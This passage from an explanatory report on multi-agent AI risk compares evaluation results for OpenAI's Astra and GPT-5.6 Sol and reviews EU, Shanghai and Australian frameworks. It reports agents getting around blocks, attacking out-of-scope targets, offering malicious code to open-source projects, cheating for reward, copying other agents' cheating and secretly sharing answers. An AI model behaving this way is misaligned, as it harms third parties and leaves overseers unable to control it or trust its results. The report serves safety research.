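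There is some evidence that Astra respects limits better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated workplaces where OpenAI blocked agents with a warning, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. On very hard ExploitGym tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked a planted service outside its task 55.4% of the time. Astra never attacked the service, and it solved 1.3% of the tasks legitimately. OpenAI built that test after the incident but says it didn't train Astra on such planted services.

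The UK AI Security Institute's results were less reassuring. The institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by offering malicious code to open-source projects. When the instructions more explicitly ruled it out, the number fell to 2 of 500. Whether Astra stays in scope therefore still depends heavily on whether its instructions state the limit. All these tests compare finished models, so they can't show which of OpenAI's changes made the difference. Each test also involves only one agent at a time.

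### Frameworks from the EU, Shanghai and Australia

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but the Act is binding. Anthropic's compliance framework covers both the code and California's law on frontier AI.

The code's chapter on safety and security names four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. It lists collusion, miscoordination and conflict with other AI systems among the tendencies that could give rise to these risks, not as a separate risk. These tendencies concern coordination rather than specialisation or persistence. Developers who take them seriously have a reason to test groups of agents, though running a thousand agents to look for a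 tendency is much harder than considering it on paper.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework is a non-binding research programme that comes with test results. Its first version, by Liu and colleagues, covered seven kinds of risk, including collusion. The February 2026 version updates five of them, but not collusion. It focuses more on persistence, through tests of what Liu and colleagues call "misevolution". For example, an agent may save an unsafe shortcut in its memory and reuse it, or build a flawed tool and keep relying on it.

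Researchers found that cheating for reward and reuse of unsafe tools remained too common to ignore. Reminding agents about safety in the prompt gave only superficial protection. In a group, a shared store would pass the same shortcut or tool to every agent that reads it.

Liu and colleagues also followed OpenClaw agents as they used Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to see whether reading other agents' posts made them less safe. They concluded that it "may not lead to degradation". This is mildly encouraging about coordination, but the agents were only reading and posting on a public site and, unlike OpenAI's agents in July, had no common obstacle. The framework's updated tests don't address specialisation directly.

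The Australian government funded two reports by the Gradient Institute, a research organisation. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, consider groups in which one organisation controls every agent. Their premise is that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". They describe six types of failure, all of which have counterparts in the cases from 2025 and 2026:

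| Type of failure | What happens | A case that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | One error spreads and others build on it | Agents in a simulated town preparing for a resident who did not exist |
| Communication failure | Agents misread or lose information, or talk in circles | An agent that knew the required username format and never passed it on |
| Monoculture collapse | Agents on similar models share a weakness | Eighteen of 30 agents starting the same job |
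| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce one another's errors | Agents that refused to cheat until they saw others doing it |
| Deficient theory of mind | Agents misjudge what others know or want | Groups that failed to combine evidence spread among four members |
| Mixed motives | Choices that suit each agent hurt them all | Agents that flooded a job queue with 2.4 million requests |

Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages, with the harm a failure could do increasing gradually. An organisation would begin with simulations and later observe the system in limited real use. Along the way, it would compare the results with suitable baselines and have people try to break the system. A single test can mislead, so they look for agreement between several kinds of evidence. They call their methods a toolkit rather than a prescription and leave each organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable.

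All six types describe groups that work badly. A checklist of malfunctions could miss a group that coordinates well on something it shouldn't be doing, and the most worrying thing about the Hugging Face attack was how much the group achieved. The 2025 report concentrates on unreliable agents on the grounds that they caused most of the risk to organisations at the time.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) mentions groups that acquire abilities no member has and no responsible person approved. It sorts groups by who governs them. One organisation may control every agent, several organisations may agree on common rules, or agents may meet on public infrastructure where nobody is in charge. From the first arrangement to the third, an organisation that deploys an agent can prevent fewer and fewer of the possible failures by itself.

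This helps to explain why some incidents were hard to contain. OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute each controlled every agent they started, but once the agents reached Hugging Face or GitHub, stopping them or clearing up afterwards required another company's help. A developer that plans only for agents under its own control is relying on its sandbox to stop them from reaching outside systems.

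Both Australian reports are mainly about coordination. The 2025 report also covers specialisation, in the form of an orchestrator that delegates to specialised agents, and the 2026 report covers agents that persist on public infrastructure. Neither report is binding. The 2026 report makes no policy recommendations and, according to its disclaimer, doesn't commit the government to any course of action.

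### Should coordination have its own threshold?

A developer that wanted to test groups of agents could set a separate threshold for coordination. It could also keep its existing thresholds for hacking, biological weapons and AI research, and test groups as well as single agents against them.

Anderson argues for assessing groups as groups, although he doesn't propose a threshold. He accepts that a single-agent test might bring out the same bad behaviour, but it can't show how a larger group would develop or what it could do. He also expects rogue groups to have more ambitious goals than typical agents, because an agent with an ambitious goal needs more help and so has more reason to recruit others. He says the evidence for this is mixed, since OpenAI's agents kept to the modest aim of passing their test.

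The best case for a separate threshold is that coordination could make a model considerably more dangerous overall by extending many harmful abilities a little, without pushing any of them over its own threshold. Coordination also calls for specific safeguards, such as separate storage for each agent, that a threshold for biological weapons would not require. The first version of the Shanghai framework, which treats collusion as a separate risk, comes closest to this approach.

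One argument for testing coordination within each risk domain is that coordination does no harm by itself. OpenAI takes that view of communication between agents, though it hasn't said that this rules out a separate threshold. Kim and colleagues also found that the effect of using a group varies enormously with the task, so a general coordination score would give no clear level at which danger begins. A test within a domain, such as whether a group can carry out a simulated break-in, measures the danger directly. The EU code similarly treats collusion as a possible source of harm in the areas it names.

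On present evidence, testing the ability of groups within each domain looks better than setting a separate threshold for coordination, because nobody has shown that skill at coordinating transfers reliably between domains. Developers could run their cyber tests with and without a shared store and lasting memory. If running large groups in every domain is too expensive, a cheap general test of coordination could help them decide which models need the full set of tests. Clear evidence of transfer would strengthen the case for a separate threshold.

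An inclination to coordinate without permission is different because it matters in every task. Agents that secretly share answers make a mathematics test as unreliable as a hacking test. A separate limit on this behaviour would make sense, but developers would struggle to verify that agents stay within it. To keep the chance that any of 1,200 independent agents attempts contact below 1%, each agent would have to try in fewer than about one run in 120,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would take roughly 360,000 runs with no attempts, more than six times the 54,218 tasks in OpenAI's simulation of Astra's coding work. Keeping the agents' storage and networks separate is likely to be easier than proving that none of them would ever try to contact another.
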